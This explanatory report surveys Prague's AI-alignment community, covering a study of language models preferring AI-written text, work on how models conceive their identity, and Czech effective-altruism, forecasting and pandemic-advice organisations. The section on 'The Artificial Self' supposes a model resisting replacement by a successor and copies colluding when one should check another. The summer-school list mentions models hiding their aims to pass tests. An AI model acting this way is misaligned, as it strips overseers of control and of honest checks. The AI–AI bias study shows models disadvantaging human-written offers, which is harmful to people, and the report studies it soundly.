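One part of the economic argument can be tested now. If companies and consumers let AI choose for them, people could lose out simply because an AI system wrote the competing offer. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested for this effect in large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The study appeared in the journal PNAS in July 2025, and its six authors included Kulveit, Gavenčiak and Böhm.

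The researchers collected human-written descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5) wrote their own versions. For a product, GPT-4 reduced the human text to a list of features to give the writing model the facts without the original wording. For an abstract, the model received the rest of the paper and a target length, because its abstracts were otherwise two to three times as long as the human ones. For a film, it received only the title and year.

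Each of the five models then read the human-written and model-written versions, without being told who had written them, and had to recommend one product, paper or film. Thirteen research assistants, six for each type of text, did the same task with the versions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Because a model-written text might simply be better, Laurito and colleagues count as bias only the amount by which models chose model-written text more often than people did.

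| Text | Model that wrote it | People who chose the model's version | Models that chose the model's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The evidence is strongest for products, where people preferred the human text and the models clearly did not. For abstracts and films, people also tended to like GPT-4's versions, so quality may explain part of the models' preference, and for GPT-3.5's film summaries there is no gap. The film test is also weaker because the models wrote from memory, so the two summaries could differ in content as well as style. There were also very few human judges, and they could say they had no preference, whereas the models had to choose, which makes the percentages harder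 to compare.

### The effect of order

Some models tend to choose whichever item comes first. Llama picked the first product 73% of the time, and GPT-4 picked the first film about as often. The researchers therefore showed every pair twice, once in each order. This prevents position from favoring either text, but it can hide part of a real preference.

Suppose a model picks the first item 80% of the time regardless of who wrote it. Over both orders, half of these choices go to the model-written text. In the remaining 20% of cases, it chooses the model-written text 90% of the time. Its overall score is:

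0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.40 + 0.18 = 58%

The score is close to what an indifferent model would get, although the model strongly prefers AI text when the order of the options does not determine its choice. The published percentages may therefore be too low for models with a strong tendency to choose by position. Correcting them is difficult because this tendency can depend on the options. In tests on colours and job candidates, *Fragile preferences* found that models favoured the first option when the options were good and later ones when they were poor.

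### What the preference means

Laurito and colleagues see two possible harms. If AI remains an assistant, people may have to pay for a good model to write their applications and offers, just to get past the models that read them. If AI systems become independent economic actors, they may gradually come to trade mostly with one another, which would be a small version of the disempowerment Kulveit describes.

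In a letter to the journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Zekai Yu (2025), a computer scientist in Hangzhou, questioned whether "bias" was the right word. Yu suggested that the models were responding to a familiar style rather than to the author's identity, and that human texts, especially those by amateurs, might be less polished. Yu also argued that if developers train models to communicate effectively, a preference for effective writing might be efficient rather than prejudiced.

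In *Reply to Yu et al* (2025), Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues said that professionals typically write product descriptions and abstracts, and that their study had included human judges specifically to check for effective writing. They accepted that style might be the cause, but argued that it would still be a mistake to treat an advert's style as evidence that the product is better. This is convincing for products but less so for abstracts, since a clearly written abstract may be a reasonable sign of a clearly written paper.

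A reanalysis in October 2026 settled a narrower question. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the original study's public data, with 21,828 valid choices, to find out whether a model favours its own writing in particular. Some models write text that every chooser likes, and some choosers lean towards AI text in general. Żatuchin removed both effects and looked at what was left when writer and chooser were the same model:

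share choosing the AI text = average + writer effect + chooser effect + own-model premium

For products, models chose their own text 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time, a premium of 1.3 percentage points. Over all three kinds of text, the premium was 1.9 points. To see whether chance could produce this, Żatuchin reassigned which chooser counted as each writer's "own" model in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen gave a premium at least as large (p = 0.14), so there is no good evidence of a real effect. The test would very probably have detected a premium of five points, but it could have missed one of two or three.

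All five models still showed the general preference for AI text, choosing GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. The models seem to have similar preferences, so a person can produce text that many of them favor with help from any one good model. Żatuchin, who runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, discloses that the answer matters to its business, but anyone can check the figures against the public data.

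### Newer models

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since released far more capable ones. The 89% figure for products therefore applies to older models and is not an estimate for those in use in December 2026. Newer models might give more weight to the product and less to the prose, or training on large amounts of AI prose might have strengthened their preference for it.

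Recent studies ask related questions and give mixed answers:

- Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, had 556 people and 13 models compare literary passages by Raymond Queneau with GPT-4's versions, with and without labels naming the author. As their title indicates, they found a preference for human writers among the models too.
- Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, looked at recruitment. According to Żatuchin's survey of the field, they found that the preference for a model's own text varied from model to model.
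- *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a comparison from global health, found that people's odds of giving a higher rating were 2.65 times as high for answers by other people. For answers from their own model family, the figure was 1.66 for Gemini and only 1.23 for GPT-5.

Żatuchin also cites work by Wu and colleagues, who found that Gemini, GPT and Claude share 79% to 84% of the rules that predict which web content they prefer. This suggests that newer models still have similar preferences, but not that they favour AI text over human text. None of these studies repeats the original experiment on current models. Doing so would be fairly cheap, and more useful with a much larger group of human judges.

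### "The Artificial Self"

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) shows that it is not obvious what counts as a model's "own" text when asking whether the model favours it. When researchers told one model that it was another, its preference followed the assigned identity rather than its true one. The effect also appeared when models assessed job candidates, security software and medical chatbots.

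Raymond Douglas, Kulveit and others wrote *The Artificial Self* (2026). Beckmann and Butlin (2026) write in *Where is the Mind?* that the paper explores the different ways language models could conceive of their own identity and what would follow from each, including for AI safety.

A language model has no single body, so it is unclear what its "self" would be. The same trained model can hold thousands of conversations at once, one computer can process several of them in parallel, and a single conversation can move between computers in different cities. The self might be the trained model, the model as it runs in one conversation, or the character it plays, such as a helpful assistant. Beckmann and Butlin find the single conversation and two views based on characters the most plausible, though they allow that there may be no single right answer. The philosopher David Chalmers prefers to identify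 the self with a conversation that can continue even if another model takes over.

The choice could affect how a system behaves. A system might resist being replaced by a successor if it identified with the trained model, but it might have little reason to resist if it identified with a single conversation. Copies that saw themselves as one agent might cooperate more readily. This would help when they share a task but would be harmful when one copy is supposed to check another.

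The subject probably belongs in ACS's programme because a theory of interactions among many AI systems and people has to define what counts as one participant, which is rarely in doubt for people but can be for AI systems. The group has also recruited researchers to study the "psychology" of language models and a fellow to work on gradual disempowerment.

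## The organisations that train researchers and advise government

Most of the organisations around ACS grew out of one small association of effective altruists. They are legally separate from the research group, but the same few people founded or run several of them.

| Organisation | Legal position | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Czech Republic | association founded in 2016 | conferences, career advice, starting new projects |
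| Czech Priorities | non-profit that split off from the association in 2018 | evidence and forecasts for public bodies |
| Epistea | association founded in 2019 and relaunched in 2022 | premises, events, legal host for other projects |
| Human-aligned AI Summer School | event that receives grants through Epistea | four-day course in alignment |

### Effective Altruism Czech Republic

Prague members of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and the risks of AI, set up the Czech Association for Effective Altruism in the second half of 2016. Its first project was the EAGxPrague conference, which drew 122 people and helped the association grow from three founders to 15 members.

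Some effective altruists in Britain and the United States took well-paid jobs to give much of the salary away. The founders soon decided that this strategy, one of the movement's usual ones, did not suit Czechia. In its strategy for 2018, the Czech Association for Effective Altruism noted that a very good Czech mathematician or computer scientist with a doctorate could earn as little as EUR 800 a month. But low pay also made research and events cheap, and Prague was easy to reach from Britain and Germany. This is probably why so much of the later work consisted of events for an international audience.

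In October 2017 the association hosted two workshops run by the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian organisation that teaches clearer thinking. Of the 60 participants, at least seven were soon working on AI safety or changing careers to work on it or related risks. The figure is encouraging, but it includes people who already worked in the field, and people worried about AI were probably more likely to sign up.

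A workshop on AI safety planned for the same summer did not happen because the organisers wanted an academic host and the senior Czech researchers who showed interest were too busy with their own grants and groups. In 2018 the association (Spolek pro efektivní altruismus in Czech) held a competition for small grants of up to CZK 120,000 for study and research in four fields, including AI safety. It promised applicants an informal process.

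According to *CZEA Strategy and "Ultimate" Report* (2020), the association's past projects included the summer school, the AI Safety Camp, an AI Safety Research Program and Effective Thesis, which helps students find useful thesis topics. Camp participants spent most of their time on their own research, while the school offered lectures by senior researchers.

Kulveit is the clearest personal link, because the Czech Association for Effective Altruism names him as organiser of its group on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. The association has since focused more on career choice, according to Future Port's *What Next Catalog 2023 2024*. Its conference returned in 2022, and Happening Next's *EAGxPrague 2025* lists another edition.

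### The Human-aligned AI Summer School

The association planned the school because beginners in AI safety had no textbooks or teachers. There have been six editions in nine summers:

- the first in 2018
- the second and third between 2018 and 2024
- the fourth on 17–20 July 2024
- the fifth on 22–25 July 2025
- the sixth on 13–16 July 2026

The school is for doctoral students, machine-learning researchers and talented students, and organisers assess applications as they arrive. Anna Gajdová, Tomáš Gavenčiak, Vojta Kovařík and Kulveit published the 2026 call on 20 May, according to GreaterWrong's *Anna Gajdova*, and expected most places to be filled by mid-June. A year earlier, the Human-Aligned AI Summer School (2025) still had places in late June and spare money to support participants, so the organisers may have had more trouble finding enough suitable people that year than funding them.

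The four days consist of lectures, small workshops, expert panels and time to discuss possible projects. Teachers focus more on ways of approaching the problem than on the latest results. The 2018 plan was aimed at people with a general quantitative education, including philosophers, but participants now need to understand current machine learning before they come.

The subjects have moved too. The Human-Aligned AI Summer School (2024) included alignment theory, which looks for principles that would hold for future systems as well as present ones, and settings with many people and AI systems. The programme of the Human-Aligned AI Summer School (2026) had five parts:

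- the older arguments for AI risk, and how they have fared against a decade of evidence. One is that a model could learn a goal of its own during training, and another that it could hide its aims in order to pass tests.
- how developers train leading models after the first stage of learning from text, for example by shaping a model's character or rewarding answers that a computer can check
- ways of understanding AI systems, from tracing the computations inside a model to studying its "psychology"
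- whether different AI systems come to represent the world in similar ways
- alignment in a society of many people, institutions and AI systems, which is the research programme of ACS

Including the first part is a good sign, because a school that recruits people into a field has an incentive to present the field's founding arguments as settled.

The fifth school had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future. Longterm Wiki's *Grant*, an entry in a grants database, lists Epistea as the recipient and describes a conference planned for 120 participants, though attendance may have been lower. It is unclear how many participants at any of the six schools went on to work in alignment.

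Several of the same people have taught younger students at PAIR, a summer programme on AI and rationality for ages 16 to 21. PAIR lists Kulveit as a camp director in 2023 and 2024 and Gajdová in 2024. It also lists Gavenčiak and Raymond Douglas as past instructors.

### Epistea

Kulveit and a few collaborators founded Epistea in 2019 to research and teach rationality. That summer they ran an experimental workshop on how groups reason. The pandemic stopped the workshops planned for 2020, and most of the original staff left. Irena Kotíková, who was looking for a legal host for her own projects, relaunched Epistea with Kulveit in 2022 and took over as its leader.

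*Announcing a new organization* describes Epistea as a service organisation for projects on rationality, effective altruism and "existential security" (protection against disasters that could end humanity or ruin its future). Epistea can act as a fiscal sponsor, receiving and administering grants for projects without a legal body of their own. It supports ACS, the summer school and PIBBSS, a research programme on parallels between intelligent behaviour in living systems, societies and AI.

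Epistea's Prague premises, Fixed Point, had up to 50 desks on five floors, a common room for 60 people and a guesthouse with ten beds. Epistea's *Announcing the Prague community space Fixed Point* reports 350 visitors in 2022. That year the house hosted the Prague Fall Season, a few months in which people working on related problems lived and worked near one another. Epistea repeated the season from 1 September to 10 December 2023, with a residency programme (Epistea, 2023).

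Early subsidies kept the house cheap, but in 2023 Epistea was moving to paid membership at EUR 880 a month. The price was based on running costs and included lunch. If every desk were let at full price, membership fees would bring in EUR 44,000 a month, but Epistea gave discounts to students and people with irregular incomes, and was still looking for a long-term funder. A desk cost more than the lowest salary for a good researcher in the 2018 strategy, so Prague's cost advantage had become less obvious, at least for Czech members without a grant.

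### Czech Priorities and its forecasts

Czech Priorities describes itself as aligned with effective altruism, but most of its work is for Czech officials. Jan Kleňha, who chaired the association in 2017, left that October for a project of the same name at the Copenhagen Consensus, a think tank that compares the costs and benefits of policies. He had worked half-time for the association for almost no pay.

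The organisation ran a forecasting tournament called OPTIONS in 2021 because reliable COVID-19 forecasts were scarce. The tournament was meant to help with emergencies that need a quick response, such as epidemics, cyberattacks and international conflicts, so it is close to the study of catastrophic risk. The state's Technology Agency funded it, and public bodies including the National Cyber and Information Security Agency helped write the questions.

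According to Czech Priorities' *Czech forecasting project summary* (2022), 848 people registered, 534 passed a short training session in judging probabilities and 238 completed all four rounds. They made more than 10,000 forecasts, and the best 30 won between $100 and $1,500. The organisers ranked them by Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is:

(forecast probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not

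On the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Ranking people by this score identifies the best forecasters in the group, but a ministry would also need to know how much better the group as a whole did than 0.25, or than the ministry's own analysts.

Czech Priorities also used a tournament in a study of global megatrends for the government. Forecasters predicted what a panel of experts would conclude, and the experts could read the forecasters' arguments before deciding. *Improving national strategic foresight with the use of forecasting tournaments* (2022) found the method feasible and suggests it made participants better at predicting the group's consensus. This is weaker than showing that they became better at predicting events, because the experts could be wrong. According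 to Czech Priorities, the megatrends study became a basis for the national strategy for funding research and innovation.

FORPOL was the largest attempt to bring forecasts into ministries. It ran from October 2022 to March 2023, funded by the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, and sixteen public institutions and departments took part. The Ministry of Labour, for example, chose insolvency and debt enforcement as its topic. Staff from Czech Priorities helped each partner turn its topic into two to four precise questions, which forecasters discussed for three weeks on Metaculus. The partner then received a report giving the probabilities and the reasons for them. Czech Priorities says that its partner in the debt case acted on the report while the state was redesigning debt relief, but it does not name a decision that the report changed.

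Measuring accuracy was difficult because ministries often asked about the distant future, and many questions still had no answer when the tournament ended.

### The forecast of Ukrainian refugees

When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the forecasters estimated how many refugees would come to Czechia, without a ministry having asked them to. Czech Priorities turned the estimate into two scenarios of 300,000 and 500,000 arrivals. At the time, widely quoted estimates for the end of the year were in the tens of thousands.

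The actual number of refugees was more than 430,000, which was inside the range and far above the common estimates. Czech Priorities and the Czech research organisation PAQ Research used the scenarios in a study of how to integrate the refugees. According to Czech Priorities' *Forecasting in the Czech public administration*, several ministries drew on the study when they designed support for housing, schooling and employment. The Ministry of Regional Development later brought questions about refugee accommodation to FORPOL.

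This is good evidence that the forecasters were useful in at least one crisis, but not that they were accurate in general. Czech Priorities chose the example after the fact, and the two scenarios had no probabilities, so they can't be given a Brier score. The forecast probably also mattered because it was part of a study that ministries needed anyway. Czech Priorities found that partners seldom acted on forecasts that were merely interesting or supported a position they already held.

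The tournaments produced a standing team of forecasters, whose questions appear on Metaculus under *Odborný Predikční Tým*. Several recent questions drew only four to ten forecasters each. In one of them, the team gave a 25% chance that Aisle, the company of Ondřej Vlček, a member of the Government Council for AI, will have at least three Fortune 500 customers by mid-2027.

### Advice during the pandemic

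The community's closest contact with the Czech government came during COVID-19, when Kulveit stopped working on alignment for a year. In *What we tried*, an account he published as Jan K, he says he helped design the country's contact-tracing system in March 2020 and spent between several dozen and a few hundred hours in meetings with members of the government. According to his MATS profile, he also advised the World Health Organization and the EU's disease control agency.

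Later in 2020 he was on the small committee that designed PES, a system that converted data about the epidemic into a risk index and recommended one of five levels of restrictions. The government adopted PES but followed it loosely. On 3 December it relaxed restrictions to level 3, although many regions were still at level 4 on the index. It returned to level 4 on 18 December, a day after the index reached level 5.

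*Pes* means "dog", and Kulveit wrote that the master, not the dog, was deciding. The Health Ministry replied that nobody could apply the system like a robot, and that experts also considered deaths, testing and the load on hospitals. That is a reasonable defence of overriding an index, but Kulveit also said that officials had changed how tests counted towards the index without consulting the modellers, which lowered it. CNN Prima News' *Vláda se podle poradce neřídila systémem PES* reports both sides.

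In March 2021 Kulveit helped create MeSES, an advisory group at the Health Ministry that included doctors, epidemiologists, lawyers, economists and sociologists. Visegrad Group's *New expert group to help Czech politicians fight COVID-19* (2021) reported that Petr Smejkal, an epidemiologist, led it. The ministry stopped working with the group after about two months. In the days before, 12 doctors, including the rector of Charles University, had criticised the group's work, and Smejkal had criticised the government.

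MeSES seems to have influenced the government while it lasted. Martin Buchtík, a sociologist in the group, told CNN Prima News that the government had kept to the general course MeSES recommended for leaving the last pandemic wave. Robert Plaga, then minister of education, publicly thanked Kulveit and other members for advice based on data, in a message included in CNN Prima News' *Pandemii zase budou řídit pocity premiéra a ministra* (2021).

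In *Odpověď na žádost o poskytnutí informace* (2021), the Health Ministry reported paying MeSES only CZK 80,280 in total, or roughly EUR 3,000, under a single contract for coordination, minutes and press work. MeSES continued as an independent group. When Petr Fiala's new cabinet decided not to extend the state of emergency, Kulveit called the cabinet's behaviour "crazy", according to CNN Prima News' *Vědec Kulveit*.

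Kulveit claims little credit for Czechia's mild first wave. Asked why the later waves went so badly, he pointed out that the country had changed its health minister four times and that ministers' interest in outside advice varied greatly. An adviser without a formal position can lose access as soon as the minister changes.

### Contacts with the state on AI

None of these contacts was about AI policy. MPO was a FORPOL partner, but its topic was the future of industry. Czech Priorities also discussed foresight with Petr Pavel during his successful presidential campaign. In 2025 several of its staff contributed to *Building capacity for evidence-informed policymaking in governance and public administration*, a study by Bouchal, Čech and colleagues of how the Czech state uses evidence.

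There is no documented case of Prague's alignment community changing the national AI strategy, the Czech position on the AI Act or the bill on supervision. Private advice may leave no public trace, and Kulveit says confidentiality limits what he can disclose even about the pandemic. But his COVID work appeared in the press and in ministry documents within months, and no similar record exists for AI.

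Andrej Babiš, who now chairs the Government Council for AI, was prime minister when Kulveit advised on the epidemic. It is hard to say whether this shared history helps, given how the cooperation ended.

### Funding and self-evaluation

A few foreign donors and funds within effective altruism pay for much of this work. Timothy Telleen-Lawton paid for the association's first full-time coordinator in 2018 with money from a donor lottery, in which many people pool their gifts and one of them, drawn at random, decides where the money goes. He was also the first to fund Epidemic Forecasting, the international modelling project that Kulveit started in 2020. When Epistea announced its relaunch, it had no institutional funding and relied on project grants and fees.

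Kulveit and Leech describe the risk in *How we failed* (2022). In June 2020 their team wanted $100,000 to $500,000 for a model that they believed could warn Western countries of new COVID-19 waves about three months ahead. A large funder outside effective altruism offered money, but Oxford University could not accept it in a way that would let the team hire forecasters in time, and the funder's checks on charities were too slow and costly for a grant of that size. No effective altruist funder stepped in. The episode shows how few alternatives the team had, although Kulveit and Leech acknowledge their conflict of interest and nobody can know how well the model would have worked.

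Czech Priorities is less exposed because it has also won state money. But a public funder is more likely to pay for forecasts about drug policy or cyberattacks than for research on losing control of AI, so ACS and the summer school may not be able to do the same.

The organisations' evaluations of themselves are surprisingly candid. Czech Priorities estimates in *Forecasting for Policy (FORPOL)* (2023) that only about a quarter of promising contacts in government stay to the end of the process. A "handful" of partners had acted on the reports. Others said they had used them, but Czech Priorities had seen no evidence of it. Weekly participation fell from around 160 forecasters to 40 during the tournament.

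Even a candid organisation needs an outside check, and the association learned why when its early project Help Effectively failed. The project offered to measure the impact of Czech charities, but most of them wanted to hear that their work was good and needed only small changes. The association concluded that needing to please customers could corrupt its staff's reasoning. An organisation that reports to its own donors faces similar pressure.

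A fairly simple way to test the summer school's effect would be for the organisers to ask every applicant, including those they turned away, what they were working on two years later. The comparison would be imperfect, since the school presumably accepts the stronger candidates, but it would be a better measure than the number of participants.
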